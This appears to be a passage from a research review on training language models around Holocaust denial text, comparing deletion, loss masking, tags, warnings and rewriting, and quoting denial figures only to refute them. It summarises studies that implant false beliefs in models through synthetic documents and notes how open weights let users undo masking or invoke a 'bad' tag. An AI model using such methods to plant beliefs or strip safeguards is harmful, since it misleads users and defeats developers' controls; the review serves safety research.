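Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between controlling a model's style and controlling its knowledge. A model that has to be polite must still discuss the same subjects, so it has to represent toxicity separately from them, whereas a model that shouldn't give medical advice can avoid medicine altogether. Rebutting denial is closer to the task in the 4chan experiment, because the model has to keep discussing the Holocaust while rejecting the denier's claims.

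The effect of exposure also depends on how researchers control the model afterwards. 4chan text produced the largest gains with steering, which depends directly on finding a clean direction for the concept. Refusal training is a form of fine-tuning on example answers, and with that kind of fine-tuning, having 10% 4chan text in the data lowered toxicity by only 4% on ToxiGen and 8% on RealToxicityPrompts. The two experiments therefore conflict very little where their methods are most alike. Exposure also helped with preference training, which is common in chatbot development, lowering toxicity by 29% and 56% on the same two benchmarks.

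The results also depend on whether the filter deletes documents or tokens. Deleting medical documents made refusal training work worse than leaving them in, which agrees with the 4chan experiment. Only token removal made it work better. But token removal would prepare a model poorly for rebuttal, because a filter that removed every denial claim would also remove the claims that debunking pages quote, and the model would read rebuttals without seeing what they rebut.

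The biggest obstacle to applying the 4chan result to denial is the amount of text required. The smallest nonzero share of 4chan text in the experiment was 5%, and 10% worked best. For denial to make up 10% of a ten-trillion-token corpus, a developer would need a trillion tokens of it, far more than deniers are likely to have written. A developer could instead leave in the small amount that occurs naturally, but if the toy experiment is any guide, a concept that rare could stay entangled whether or not a filter removed it.

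Adding toxic text also makes the base model more toxic until someone corrects it. On RealToxicityPrompts, the unsteered model with 10% 4chan text scored almost 50% higher than the clean one. A company that runs its own chatbot can always keep steering on, but if it releases the weights, anyone can run the model without steering. A developer who added denial to an open model in the hope of controlling it later would be taking a similar risk.

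### Training only on safe text

A cautious developer might go further than either experiment and remove everything that looks harmful. Maini and colleagues scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5, then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on data that included rewritten versions of harmful pages, examples of refusals and tags on unsafe passages. The success rate of attacks fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. Because they made several changes at once, the result doesn't show what removing harmful text alone would do.

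*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of exposure. The team, which included Maini, trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens. One model read only safe text. The others received the rewritten pages and refusals from the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. With ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four base models when given the beginnings of harmful requests to complete. Sam and colleagues describe this result as consistent with Maini and colleagues' findings and with the 4chan experiment. Linear probes also separated safe from harmful text more cleanly in models that received the additional material earlier.

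This is evidence against training only on safe text, but it is not evidence for keeping harmful text in its original form. The safe-only model's training data lacked the harmful material, explanations of it, and examples of how to refuse. No model in the experiment was trained on the harmful pages with nothing added. For Holocaust denial, the nearest equivalent to an explained version of a harmful page is a debunking page, which a careful filter would keep.

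The safe-only model also recalled fewer facts, correctly answering 6.0% of the questions on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, compared with 12.7% for the model that had the additional material from the start. Their average scores across seven tests were much closer, at 36.1% and 37.2%. Sam and colleagues attribute the advantage to the quality of the rewritten text, so the quiz result may have little to do with harmful content.

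Some of the harm from safe-only training may also come from what a safety filter counts as unsafe. One of the pages that Maini and colleagues rewrote was a short, factual caption to a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota. A filter that flags such a page would probably also flag captions to photographs of Nazi mass shootings or camps. A model trained only on the remaining pages would miss evidence of the Holocaust as well as denial of it, so judging by its failures would overstate the harm of removing denial alone.

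## Training on denial passages without teaching the model to write them

Deleting a denial passage from the training data stops a model from learning to write it, but also from learning what it says. Wang and colleagues designed Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate (SLUNG) to teach a model what risky text says without teaching it to write such text. The method leaves the text in the data and changes only how the training software scores the model's predictions of it. It builds on loss masking, which Rathi and Radford used to remove medical knowledge rather than preserve understanding.

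### How the method works

A classifier labels each token in the training text as high-risk or low-risk. The model then reads the whole document in order, high-risk tokens included. The software scores low-risk tokens in the ordinary way and high-risk tokens by a different rule. If pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i, and lᵢ is 1 for a high-risk token and 0 for a low-risk one, the loss for a document is the sum over all its tokens of:

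(1 − lᵢ) × (−ln pᵢ) + lᵢ × Rᵢ

In the masked variant, Rᵢ is always 0, so the model gets no feedback on its prediction of a high-risk token. In the unlikelihood variant, Rᵢ is −ln(1 − pᵢ), a penalty that grows as the model becomes more likely to write the token.

A short debunking paragraph might read, "Deniers claim that only 271,000 people died. That number counts death certificates from 13 camps." A good classifier would mark "only 271,000 people died" as high-risk and leave the rest unmarked. The table uses made-up probabilities for three of the words and treats "271,000" as a single token for simplicity.

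| Token | Label | Probability | Ordinary loss | Masked | Unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 271,000 | High-risk | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0 | 0.11 |
| certificates | Low-risk | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 13 | Low-risk | 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

Ordinary training would make the model more likely to write "271,000" after "Deniers claim that only". Masking doesn't train the model to write the number, and the unlikelihood penalty makes the number slightly less likely. The penalty is small here because the model was already unlikely to write the number. At a probability of 0.9, the penalty would be 2.30, so it is largest for the claims the model is most likely to repeat.

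### How a model learns from tokens it is not trained to write

The high-risk words stay in the model's context when it predicts the words that follow. A model that did not use the claim would have little basis for predicting "13" before "camps" rather than any other number. It might give "13" a probability of 0.02, for a loss of 3.91. A model that had connected the 271,000 figure with the list of certificates might give it 0.25, for a loss of 1.39. The model can lower its loss by those 2.5 points only by using the claim.

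The software calculates how each weight contributed to the error on "13", including the weights that processed "271,000" a few words earlier. It therefore adjusts how the model processes the claim without training it to write the claim. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes every training token as having two roles, first as a target for the model to predict and then as context for everything after it. Loss masking removes a token's role as a target but leaves it as context.

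This works only if the claim helps to predict the reply. If every refutation in the data were just "This is a lie", the model could learn to write that after anything that sounded like denial, without learning what was wrong with any particular claim. Predicting a debunking page that explains the death certificates depends much more on understanding the claim it answers.

### The experiment with toxic Reddit posts

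Wang and colleagues first tested SLUNG on toxic language. They continued pretraining OLMo 1B on about 4 billion tokens, including about 212 million (5%) from Reddit text they had added. To measure understanding, they trained probes on the model's activations to identify toxic comments in CivilComments, a large set of news-site comments labeled for toxicity. To measure output, they had the models continue sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts.

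Both variants recognised toxicity better than a model trained normally on the same text, and Wang and colleagues report that neither variant produced more toxic output. Adding only the non-toxic Reddit sentences did not improve recognition, so the toxic sentences seem to have caused the improvement. The 4chan experiment did not include this comparison.

Leaving toxic text in context gives the model an incentive to use it when predicting what comes next, which explains why SLUNG can do better than deletion. It is less clear why SLUNG also did better than ordinary training, which leaves the same text in context and so creates the same incentive.

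A smaller experiment varied the amount of toxic text from 20 million to 320 million tokens, in training runs of a billion tokens. More toxic text improved recognition under both ordinary training and masking. It also made the output more toxic, though by much less under masking. Each model was trained only once, but the pattern suggests that masking limits imitation without fully preventing it.

The unlikelihood variant also made the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit posts, possibly because the penalty pushed it away from the way people write on Reddit in general. Wang and colleagues suggest masking where this side effect matters. It would matter a great deal for Holocaust denial, because the harmless text most similar to denial is Holocaust history, and a model steered away from that vocabulary would be worse at rebutting denial.

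### The experiment with invented authors

A second experiment is closer to denial because it tests facts instead of tone. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 1B on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about fictional authors, so the model could not have learned about them earlier. They trained it only on the answers and marked the fictional authors' names as high-risk. Then they asked the questions and counted how often the model wrote a name. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the facts were right.

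| Training | Answers containing a name | Fully correct | Partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masked | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The untrained model mostly copied names from the questions. The masked model almost never wrote a name, but it could still identify what an author was known for. When asked about the fictional author Roshni Rahman, the untrained model described her as an Indian actress, while the masked model began its reply with "She" and correctly gave her genre as chick lit.

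The test with invented authors is a fairly good analogy for rebuttal. The question supplies the name, much as a user supplies the denial claim, and the model has to produce the facts. Masking kept about 70% of the improvement in fully correct answers that ordinary training gave, and the unlikelihood variant kept about 76%. With toxic language, by contrast, SLUNG had beaten ordinary training on understanding. A developer who wants a model to know exactly what is wrong with the 271,000 figure can probably expect a result closer to the one for the invented authors.

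The models' habit of avoiding names could also make them less useful for some questions. A model that avoided writing "271,000" could still answer a user who quoted the number by calling it "that figure", but it would be less helpful to a teacher who asked which false statistics pupils are likely to see online.

Kosireddy and Lucas (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization*, found the same separation in a much smaller test. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early model with about 125 million parameters, on company emails. In 100 of the emails, they inserted an odd three-word phrase and ended the message with a notice that it had been modified. The model trained with the phrase masked never wrote it unprompted in 100 attempts, while the ordinarily trained model wrote it in 6% of attempts. When given the phrase, the model trained with masking produced the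 notice 89% of the time, compared with 75% for the ordinary model, so a masked phrase can still trigger a learned reply.

However, these experiments tested for a fixed string, either an author's name or an exact phrase, whereas deniers can reword a claim in many ways. A name is also not a false claim, so neither experiment shows whether a model trained on masked falsehoods becomes more likely to agree with them.

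### When no refutation follows the claim

The toxic posts in the Reddit experiment came with harmless sentences for the model to learn from, but a denial tract contains no refutation. If a classifier marks the whole tract as high-risk, the masked loss is zero throughout, and the model learns no more than if the developer had deleted it. The unlikelihood variant would discourage the model from writing the denier's words but would not teach it to rebut them.

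Marking only the bluntest claims could be worse. Suppose the tract goes on, "Historians have never explained this discrepancy." A classifier might well leave that sentence unmarked, and training would then teach the model to write it. The model would still have an incentive to use the marked claim, but it would be learning what a denier says next.

SLUNG therefore suits documents in which somebody answers the denier, such as debunking pages, forum threads with informed replies, or the transcripts of Irving's libel case. But a careful filter would keep most of these. For those documents, SLUNG would only stop the model from learning to write the claims they quote, which could be a drawback because a rebuttal often has to restate a claim before correcting it. SLUNG would help most clearly with hostile threads that contain one or two good replies, because a document filter would probably delete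 the whole thread.

The mask also has to cover the words that make a number misleading. The 271,000 figure is false only as a count of deaths. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) studied a similar case, a misleading claim from Facebook posts about arson in the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, and varied the number of people and the wording separately. Models trained on misleading wording about arrests learned to assert that people had been arrested for arson, even when the number in the training text stayed at 24. Masking "271,000" but leaving "people died in the Holocaust, the Red Cross admits" would probably fail in the same way.

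Their work also suggests that direct questions are not enough to test a masked model. In a card game that depended on knowing capital cities, truthful correction restored the models' answers about the capitals but not the decisions that depended on those answers. A model that gives the correct death toll when asked might still use the false one in a summary or a calculation.

### Finding the words to mask

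SLUNG makes one kind of classifier error much less harmful. A document filter that can't distinguish quoted claims from endorsed ones removes fact-checks along with denial tracts. Under SLUNG, the classifier can mark the claim in both, and the model still learns from the refutation because it stays in the training data.

Marking the rebuttal by mistake, as GPT-4 did with some rebuttals of vaccine claims, is more serious. Masking would then fail to train the model to write the rebuttal, while the unlikelihood variant would train it not to, which is a second reason to prefer masking for denial.

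Labelling single tokens is feasible, at least for an easier subject. Rathi and Radford built a classifier for medical tokens that scored 0.894 on web pages, on a scale that combines the share of medical tokens it caught with the share of its flags that were correct. It reads the text in both directions because the surrounding words show whether "virus" is about disease or computers. They also extended its training labels to neighbouring words so that it would learn to flag all of "insert the catheter", not just "catheter". Denial is harder to label because a polite denial claim uses the ordinary vocabulary of history, whereas medicine has its own, so a classifier would need to have learned some of that history to find the claim.

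A developer might be able to choose which tokens to mask without writing a definition of denial. In *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one reference model on harmful answers and another on useful ones, then compared their losses on every token. They dropped the tokens that the harmful model predicted much better than the useful one. For denial, one reference model could be trained on denial tracts and the other on histories of the Holocaust. If the denial model gave "271,000" a probability of 0.4 after "only", and the history model gave it 0.01, the difference in loss would be 3.7 and the token would rank high among those to mask.

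Li and colleagues used the method only in fine-tuning, where it improved both safety and usefulness compared with dropping whole examples. Its obvious weakness for denial is that the comparison picks out words that deniers favour, whether or not they are false. It might therefore fail to distinguish a new lie in an academic style from real history.

### Later work on masking

Wang and colleagues tested SLUNG on OLMo 1B after the model had already been trained on a large web corpus. Masking new passages does not remove what a model has already learned to write. They leave training from scratch to future work, along with tests of whether the method makes models harder to manipulate through prompts.

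Rathi and Radford did mask tokens from the start, though their aim was to remove knowledge. When they fine-tuned their largest models to restore medical ability, they needed about four times as much text after token removal as after loss masking. Yuan and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper in which Kosireddy and Lucas found that a model's internal states still encode masked text. That is an advantage for recognition, but it suggests that anyone with the weights of an open model could undo masking more easily than deletion.

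Yuan and colleagues' own experiment poses the most direct challenge. They replaced about 10% of the words in a training corpus with plausible wrong ones, then masked the loss at those positions. Masking repaired none of the harm, though it should have repaired some if the harm came from learning to write the wrong words. The masked GPT-2 model was slightly worse at predicting clean text than one trained on the errors in the ordinary way, and a second model, SmolLM2, did about the same either way. Adding a signal to the input that marked the wrong words as unreliable repaired about 40% of the damage in both models.

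In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the wrong words apparently did their harm as context, which masking leaves unchanged. This is a concern for denial text, because a fluent falsehood is a kind of plausible wrong word. But the text after each error in the experiment continued as if the error were not there, so it taught the model nothing useful about the error, whereas a refutation responds to the claim before it. They found that plausible replacements did more damage than implausible ones only when they didn't fit the words that followed, so masking should work much better on a debunking page than on a corpus full of random errors. The experiment measured general prediction, not whether the models recognised or repeated the errors.

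Other researchers have masked a marker instead of the passage itself. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) train the model normally on hazardous sentences and mask only a special marker placed before them. They argue that a model refuses more precisely when it has learned the answers it must withhold. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) compares two otherwise identical models and finds that the one trained with the marker masked is markedly safer than the one trained to write the marker. The researchers say the reason is poorly understood.

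## Marking denial text with tags, warnings or rebuttals

SLUNG leaves denial passages as they are and changes how the training software scores them. A developer can instead change the documents. The smallest change is to add a tag, a short code before a passage that marks the passage as good or bad. A warning is longer, usually a sentence or two stating that the passage is false. The largest change is a rewrite, which turns the passage into an account of the claim and what is wrong with it. Tags and warnings can help a model recognise denial and avoid repeating it, but they contain no historical evidence, so the model has to learn the evidence for a rebuttal from other documents.

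### How conditional training works

Researchers call training on tagged text "conditional training". Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used a classifier to score every sentence of a training corpus for toxicity. They put a "good" tag before each sentence that scored below a toxicity threshold and a "bad" tag before the rest, then trained a model on the tagged text in the ordinary way.

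An ordinary model learns one set of probabilities for the next token, which depends only on the text so far. A model trained with tags learns two:

p(next token | text so far, good tag)

p(next token | text so far, bad tag)

To request good text, the developer puts the good tag at the start of the output. In his thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak also describes setting the probability of both tags to zero while the model was generating text, so that it could not switch to a bad sentence partway through.

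Korbak and colleagues wanted an alternative to filtering, which they thought reduced models' abilities too much and made their training data less varied. They trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile. When the models generated text without a prompt, tagging lowered the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Tags also reduced toxic output when the researchers searched for prompts that would provoke it. Of the five methods they compared, including filtering and the unlikelihood penalty, tags gave the best balance between low toxicity and general ability. Tagging each sentence worked much better than tagging whole documents.

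The models were tiny by current standards. The same classifier placed the tags and scored the output, a weakness shared by the filtering experiments that used Perspective.

### Toxicity labels in plain words

In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) at Nvidia tested two kinds of label for pretraining text, using models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. One was a number, such as "toxicity: 0.1", and the other was an instruction or description, such as "This is a non-toxic post." In the version with instructions, they left about two-thirds of the text unlabelled so that the model would also learn from ordinary pages. Google used toxicity tokens in PaLM 2, a much larger model from the same year.

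Labelling text with instructions worked better than labelling it with numbers. With the non-toxic instruction in front of each prompt, the probability of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell by 61%, compared with 17% for filtering. But 54 of those 61 percentage points depended on the instruction being in the prompt. Without it, the labelled model was only slightly less toxic than an ordinary one, and filtering reduced toxicity more.

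The two methods also used different thresholds, which favoured the labels. The filter removed text that scored 0.5 or more on Perspective, about 4% of the corpus, and the researchers replaced it with harmless text. They added the non-toxic instruction only to text that scored below 0.1, so it prompted the model for much cleaner text than the filter had left. A filter that strict would have deleted about two-thirds of the corpus. Labels let a developer define "good" that narrowly without losing any text, which is a real advantage.

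Prabhumoye and colleagues also tested whether the models could identify offensive statements, with 32 worked examples in the prompt and no toxicity labels. They scored 1.3% higher on average than the ordinary model. The gain is small, but it is in the direction people who favour keeping bad text would expect.

### Later work on tags

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li et al.) compared both kinds of label with its own combination of 4chan posts and steering, and reported that steering gave a better balance between low toxicity and general ability.

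Sam and colleagues' software inserted tags at random throughout harmful pages, with a 5% chance at each token, instead of putting one tag at the start. The model therefore learned to predict the tag whenever it was in the middle of harmful text. When the model wrote, the software kept ten drafts going at once and discarded the half most likely to be followed by the tag. This worked best when the tags had been in the data from the start of pretraining. However, refusals of harmless requests rose modestly.

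The same procedure could interfere with rebuttals. If the model had learned to expect the harm tag after "only 271,000 people died", the software might discard a draft that restated the claim to correct it and keep a vaguer one that omitted the number.

### What tags would do with denial

A toxicity tag steers a model toward polite text, which may still be false. Prabhumoye and colleagues give an example in which models continue a sentence about a woman's "facts" on African Americans. The ordinary model wrote that all of them were lazy. The model given the non-toxic instruction had the woman assert that all African Americans in Philadelphia "have been treated as equals" in voting. That claim is more civil but historically false, and Holocaust denial is often polite in the same way.

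A made-up example shows how much depends on the classifier. Suppose 1,000 documents contain the sentence "Only 271,000 people died." In 900 of them a denier then argues for the claim, and in the other 100 a fact-checker refutes it. After writing the sentence, an ordinary model trained on these documents will continue like the denier about 90% of the time.

Suppose a toxicity classifier places the tags, missing 75% of the denial and wrongly flagging 20% of the debunking. These are roughly Perspective's error rates on ToxiGen and on replies to hate speech. The good tag would then go on 675 of 900 denial documents and 80 of 100 debunking pages, and a model prompted with that tag would still continue like the denier 89% of the time. A classifier built for denial that missed 10% and wrongly flagged 3% would put the good tag on 90 denial documents and 97 debunking pages, and the model would continue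 like the denier 48% of the time.

A filter using the same classifier would leave the same mixture, so tagging still requires a good classifier, but it allows a more cautious rule. A developer could reserve the good tag for museums, archives and court records, put the bad tag on known denial sites, and leave everything doubtful untagged. This rule would work poorly for deletion, because keeping only text with the good tag would discard nearly the whole corpus.

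### The objection that the model still learns to write denial

Conditional training teaches a model to produce both good and bad text, and the tag for bad text makes the bad text easy to request. If a company releases the model's weights, anyone can put that tag in front of a prompt about the gas chambers. The company can remove the tag from the vocabulary before releasing the weights, but the model would still be able to write denial.

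The usual reply is that an ordinary model trained on an unfiltered corpus also learns to write denial text, and has no tag to keep it separate. A company that hosts its own chatbot can also block the denial tag, and the tests with hostile prompts suggest that the block holds up fairly well. This is a good answer for hosted models but a weaker one for open models, which should be compared with a model that never read the tracts. A tagged model would add little for someone who wanted to copy a tract, since tracts are free online, but it could help someone who wanted a new argument tailored to a particular reader.

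### Warnings that a document is false

Unlike a tag, a warning states outright that the claim is untrue. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested warnings in *Believe It or Not*, a study of how to implant false claims in a model. They had a language model write 40,000 documents that treated one false claim as true, for example, that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, a model already trained as a chatbot, on a mix of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

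The researchers count a model as deeply believing a claim if it uses the claim in related tasks, keeps to it when someone argues against it, and represents it internally much as it represents true statements. By these measures, training on the documents often produced deep belief. Models kept to a claim even after the researchers told them it came from false training data.

Slocum and colleagues then put a disclaimer at the top of every document. One version said the document was synthetic text meant to make a model believe something false. A longer version also pointed out which parts were false. Both weakened the model's belief in "egregious" falsehoods, which contradict basic scientific or historical knowledge, but had little or no effect on its belief in more plausible claims. The model did understand the disclaimers, since it easily spotted them and recognised that the documents were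 false when asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy.

A different instruction did work when Slocum and colleagues trained the model on conversations instead of documents. Their prompt listed the false claims and told the model to pretend they were true. Once they removed the prompt, the model no longer believed the claims. The researchers think the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. The same instruction was less effective at the top of a document.

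### Editing the training signal instead of the text

Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, found much the same weakness in warnings and proposed a way around it. He fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B on invented stories, including one in which the singer Ed Sheeran wins the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and another about a fictional dentist. Some documents had strongly worded notices, before and after the text, that none of it was true.

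Penman's method alters the gradients, which determine how training changes each weight, instead of adding notices to the text. Small networks add a correction to every gradient. To train these networks, he gave a copy of the model a prompt identifying the stories as fiction, recorded its answers, and adjusted the networks until a model trained with their corrections answered the same way. The networks then worked on stories they had not been trained on. In a second version, the model learned to treat the stories as material that a safety group had planted as a test.

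The table gives the share of answers that treated the invented content as false.

| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | 24 novelists | 50 mixed subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without notices | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents with notices | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Edited gradients, "fiction" | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |
| Edited gradients, "planted test" | 99% | 90% | 93% | 98% |

Penman puts the overall rate at about 9% with notices and 91% with edited gradients. The notices barely helped. General knowledge scores stayed within the margin of error, and the models' answers about real facts surrounding the stories hardly changed.

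No one has yet tried the method at pretraining scale. Penman trained only adapters (small sets of added weights) on a single model, and the effect disappeared when he used a lower learning rate than the networks had been built for. Training the model directly on the answers of the copy that knows the stories are fiction is simpler and did about as well on the Sheeran and dentist stories, but someone has to write new questions for each subject. That may be acceptable for denial, because deniers repeat a limited set of claims.

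### Why tags can work when warnings fail

Both tags and warnings are labels in front of a text, yet tags cut toxic output sharply, while warnings hardly changed whether models treated false claims as true. Part of the reason is probably that the tags helped the model predict the text that followed and the warnings did not. In the toxicity experiments, sentences after the bad tag were ruder than sentences after the good one, so using the tag lowered the loss. In the experiments with false claims, every document about the claim had a similar warning, and the text below continued as if the warning were not there. The model could predict that text just as well by learning the claim and ignoring the warning. Penman also suspects that length matters, since a warning is short compared with the document below it.

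The tests also differed. The toxicity researchers measured what a model wrote with the good tag in its prompt, while Slocum and Penman measured its answers without any label. A model may learn from a tag when to bring up a claim without becoming less likely to treat it as true. Slocum and colleagues saw something like this when they put a meaningless tag before each synthetic document and masked the loss on the tag. The model became less likely to mention the false claim in unrelated conversations, but still treated it as true.

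Tags for denial might do better, because the corpus also contains accurate documents on the same subject. After "The number of Jewish victims was", the tag would help the model predict whether the next words were "about six million" or a denier's figure. Tagging falsehoods on many subjects might help further. In a related experiment, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) fine-tuned a model on documents about many false facts, each document with its false fact in a tag at the top, to make the model believe whatever fact the tag contained. This worked more often when the training included more facts.

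### Whether the results carry over to Holocaust denial

Slocum and Penman fine-tuned already-trained models. Many of their false claims contradicted what the models had already learned, but the fine-tuning documents about each claim all supported it. In pretraining, denial text would appear alongside accurate accounts of the Holocaust, which is among the best-documented events in any large corpus. That should make the model much harder to mislead. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, the probability a model assigned to a false claim before training accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well the claim took hold. They also cite earlier evidence that when claims in the training data conflict, which one a model learns depends partly on how often each occurs. This would favor accurate accounts of the genocide, which far outnumber denials.

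The bare claim that the Holocaust never happened therefore belongs with the egregious falsehoods, for which disclaimers had some effect. But a warning is least needed there, because a model trained on thousands of histories is unlikely to learn the claim as fact even without one.

The advantage is smaller for the details that deniers prefer to argue about. Few documents explain how the registry in Bad Arolsen counts death certificates, how many bodies a crematorium could burn, or what happened in an obscure subcamp. False statements about these details resemble what Slocum and colleagues call subtle falsehoods, technical claims that sound plausible until someone checks them. Disclaimers did almost nothing against subtle falsehoods. A model could correctly state that six million Jews died and still absorb a false figure for one camp from a document labeled with a warning.

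A source's apparent authority may not help the model choose between a denier and a historian. When the researchers replaced the people and institutions in their documents with famous ones, fictional ones or none at all, belief barely changed. The name of a museum or of a denier's invented institute would presumably do little to make the model believe a text.

Training from scratch also removes some of the protection because, unlike a finished model, a model early in pretraining has not learned the history before it is trained on false claims. Sam and colleagues' results offer some support for teaching the history first. With ordinary sampling, their models were safest when the first 20% to 60% of training used only safe text and the rewritten pages were introduced afterwards. The models that started on the rewritten pages later were also trained on fewer of them, so timing was not the only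 difference.

Strong prior knowledge may also have a drawback. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on false claims that contradict its existing knowledge can cause misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with its developers' intentions. The researchers chose 12 facts for which the model strongly preferred the true version, then trained it to answer according to a false version and never indicate that this version was false. Training on a denial tract with a warning is different because it does not teach the model to hide anything. But it still trains the model to produce statements that contradict its existing knowledge, and the contradiction is sharper for better-documented events.

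### Rewriting denial as debunking

A warning leaves the false argument intact, and most of the training signal still comes from that argument. A rewrite changes the text that the model learns to produce. According to Sam and colleagues, Maini and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to rewrite harmful web pages. It rewrote each page to keep the useful facts and explain why the content was risky and when it was acceptable to discuss it. The most harmful pages became conversations in which someone makes a dangerous request and the assistant declines.

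The model would have to explain why a denial claim is false, which is harder than explaining why a topic is dangerous. A model can warn readers about explosives without knowing much chemistry. But to rewrite a tract about the 271,000 figure, it has to know what the death certificates behind it are, and a small model that doesn't know may invent something. Repeating an invented error in thousands of rebuttals would be worse than offering no rebuttal, since deniers could point to a real mistake. The developer would need to give the model reliable pages on each claim, such as those from the Arolsen Archives, and have historians check a sample of the rewrites.

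Rewriting denial tracts as refusals would be easy but much less useful than rewriting them as rebuttals, because the model would learn to decline questions about the certificates without learning the answer.

Slocum and colleagues tried to implant false claims in models, but their findings also suggest how to write rebuttals. When they generated the same number of documents from a larger set of prompts, the model's answers to direct questions changed little, but it became much better at using the claim in related reasoning. Stating the claim clearly and repeatedly mattered more than making the documents realistic. If true claims behave the same way, a developer should have each correction written in many forms, such as an encyclopedia entry, a classroom exercise and a forum reply. The researchers paid about $80 to generate 40,000 documents on one claim, so covering a hundred denial claims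 would cost about $8,000 before any checking.

The rebuttals may not all need to be translated. A model trained only on English documents gave answers consistent with the implanted claims in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. This is encouraging for languages with little debunking text, though the four tested are all widely used online.

### What a rewrite loses

A summary such as "Deniers misuse a list of death certificates" describes the error but leaves out the deniers' own language, including the memes, the spelling "271k", the pretended reluctance and the claim about typhus that usually follows. A user who has just read a tract will repeat its wording, and a model trained only on summaries may have trouble recognising it. Rewriting denial text as summaries could therefore weaken recognition of codes and obscure variants, much as deletion could.

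A developer can avoid much of this by quoting the denier and answering each claim where it occurs, as Evans did with Irving's claims in his report to the court. The quotations preserve the wording, and each correction depends on the claim before it, unlike a warning at the top of the page, which would be the same for any tract. The developer could also mask the loss on the quotations, as in SLUNG.

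Rewriting historical documents requires more caution. *Toxicity of the Commons* considers rewriting toxic old texts, which are common in open collections of public-domain text. Nazi orders, speeches and newspapers are full of hatred of Jews, but they are also evidence of the genocide. If a model learned a softened version of a speech by Himmler, it might misquote the original to someone who could look it up. A developer could add context before and after such a document, but should not change its words.

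There is still little evidence that rewriting works. Neither Maini and colleagues nor Sam and colleagues tested it without refusals, and neither measured whether a model could refute a false claim. The case for rewriting denial text depends mostly on what a rewritten page contains.

### Five ways to treat a denial tract

The risks in the table are inferences from work on other kinds of text, since no published experiment appears to have used Holocaust denial.

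| Method | What the model can still learn from | Main risk for denial | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Histories, and debunking pages if the filter spares them | Poor recognition of codes and obscure claims; loss of debunking pages | Toxic, medical and weapons-related text, in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters pretrained from scratch |
| Loss masking | The whole document, though only the unmasked words are targets | Little benefit from a tract that nobody answers; unmasked phrases that still mislead | Mainly toxic posts and invented authors, in a 1-billion-parameter model after pretraining |
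| Tags | The whole document, sorted as good or bad | Denial on request from anyone who can use the bad tag; polite denial with a good tag | Toxic and harmful text, mostly in models of up to 1.7 billion parameters pretrained from scratch |
| Warnings | The whole document, plus a statement that it is false | Belief in plausible details despite the warning | False or invented claims, in finished models of 8 and 70 billion parameters |
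| Rewriting | The claim and its refutation, in new words | Loss of the deniers' wording; errors in the rebuttals | Harmful web pages, alongside refusals, in 1.7-billion-parameter models pretrained from scratch |

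## What post-training and search results contribute in deployed chatbots

A chatbot's answer about the Holocaust depends on pretraining, post-training, the developer's standing instructions and search results. If the last three can supply what a filter took out of the pretraining data, removing denial text does little to weaken the chatbot's rebuttals, at least for a company that runs its own chatbot.

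### Teaching rebuttals after pretraining

A developer who has filtered out denial could ask historians to write rebuttals of the common claims, then fine-tune the model on them. O'Brien and colleagues' results with biology give some reason to doubt that this would work. If a filtered model is slow to relearn a subject from an attacker's documents, it will be just as slow to relearn it from its developer's.

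Fine-tuning would have a much smaller gap to fill for denial, though. The stricter biology filter deleted every pretraining document with two or more blocklisted terms, or 8.4% of the documents. A filter based on intent would keep histories of the Holocaust, so fine-tuning would only have to add the deniers' claims, tricks and codes. Slocum and colleagues got a finished model to accept false claims by training it on 40,000 documents for each. True claims that fit what the model has already learned should be no harder to teach.

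It could be difficult to test whether fine-tuning on rebuttals had worked. O'Brien and colleagues tried to make their filtered models' ignorance more durable by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology papers to contain errors, then adding these papers to the last phase of pretraining. The models' scores on the biology test often went up instead. The researchers suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well on multiple-choice questions. A model fine-tuned on rebuttals might likewise pick the right option about the death certificates without being able to explain them.

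Fine-tuning could also teach a model to sound like a historian without giving it a historian's knowledge. The study by Rabb and colleagues showed that people's arguments for denial vary too much for any set of written rebuttals to cover them all. A model trained to answer every denial claim with confident detail might make up details when given a claim its training didn't cover.

### When a search returns a museum's page

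Retrieval avoids some of these problems because it doesn't require the model to remember anything. The chatbot's software sends a query to a search engine and adds passages from the results to the model's input, along with the user's question. The model can then use those passages in its answer. Its weights don't change, so the software has to retrieve the material again next time.

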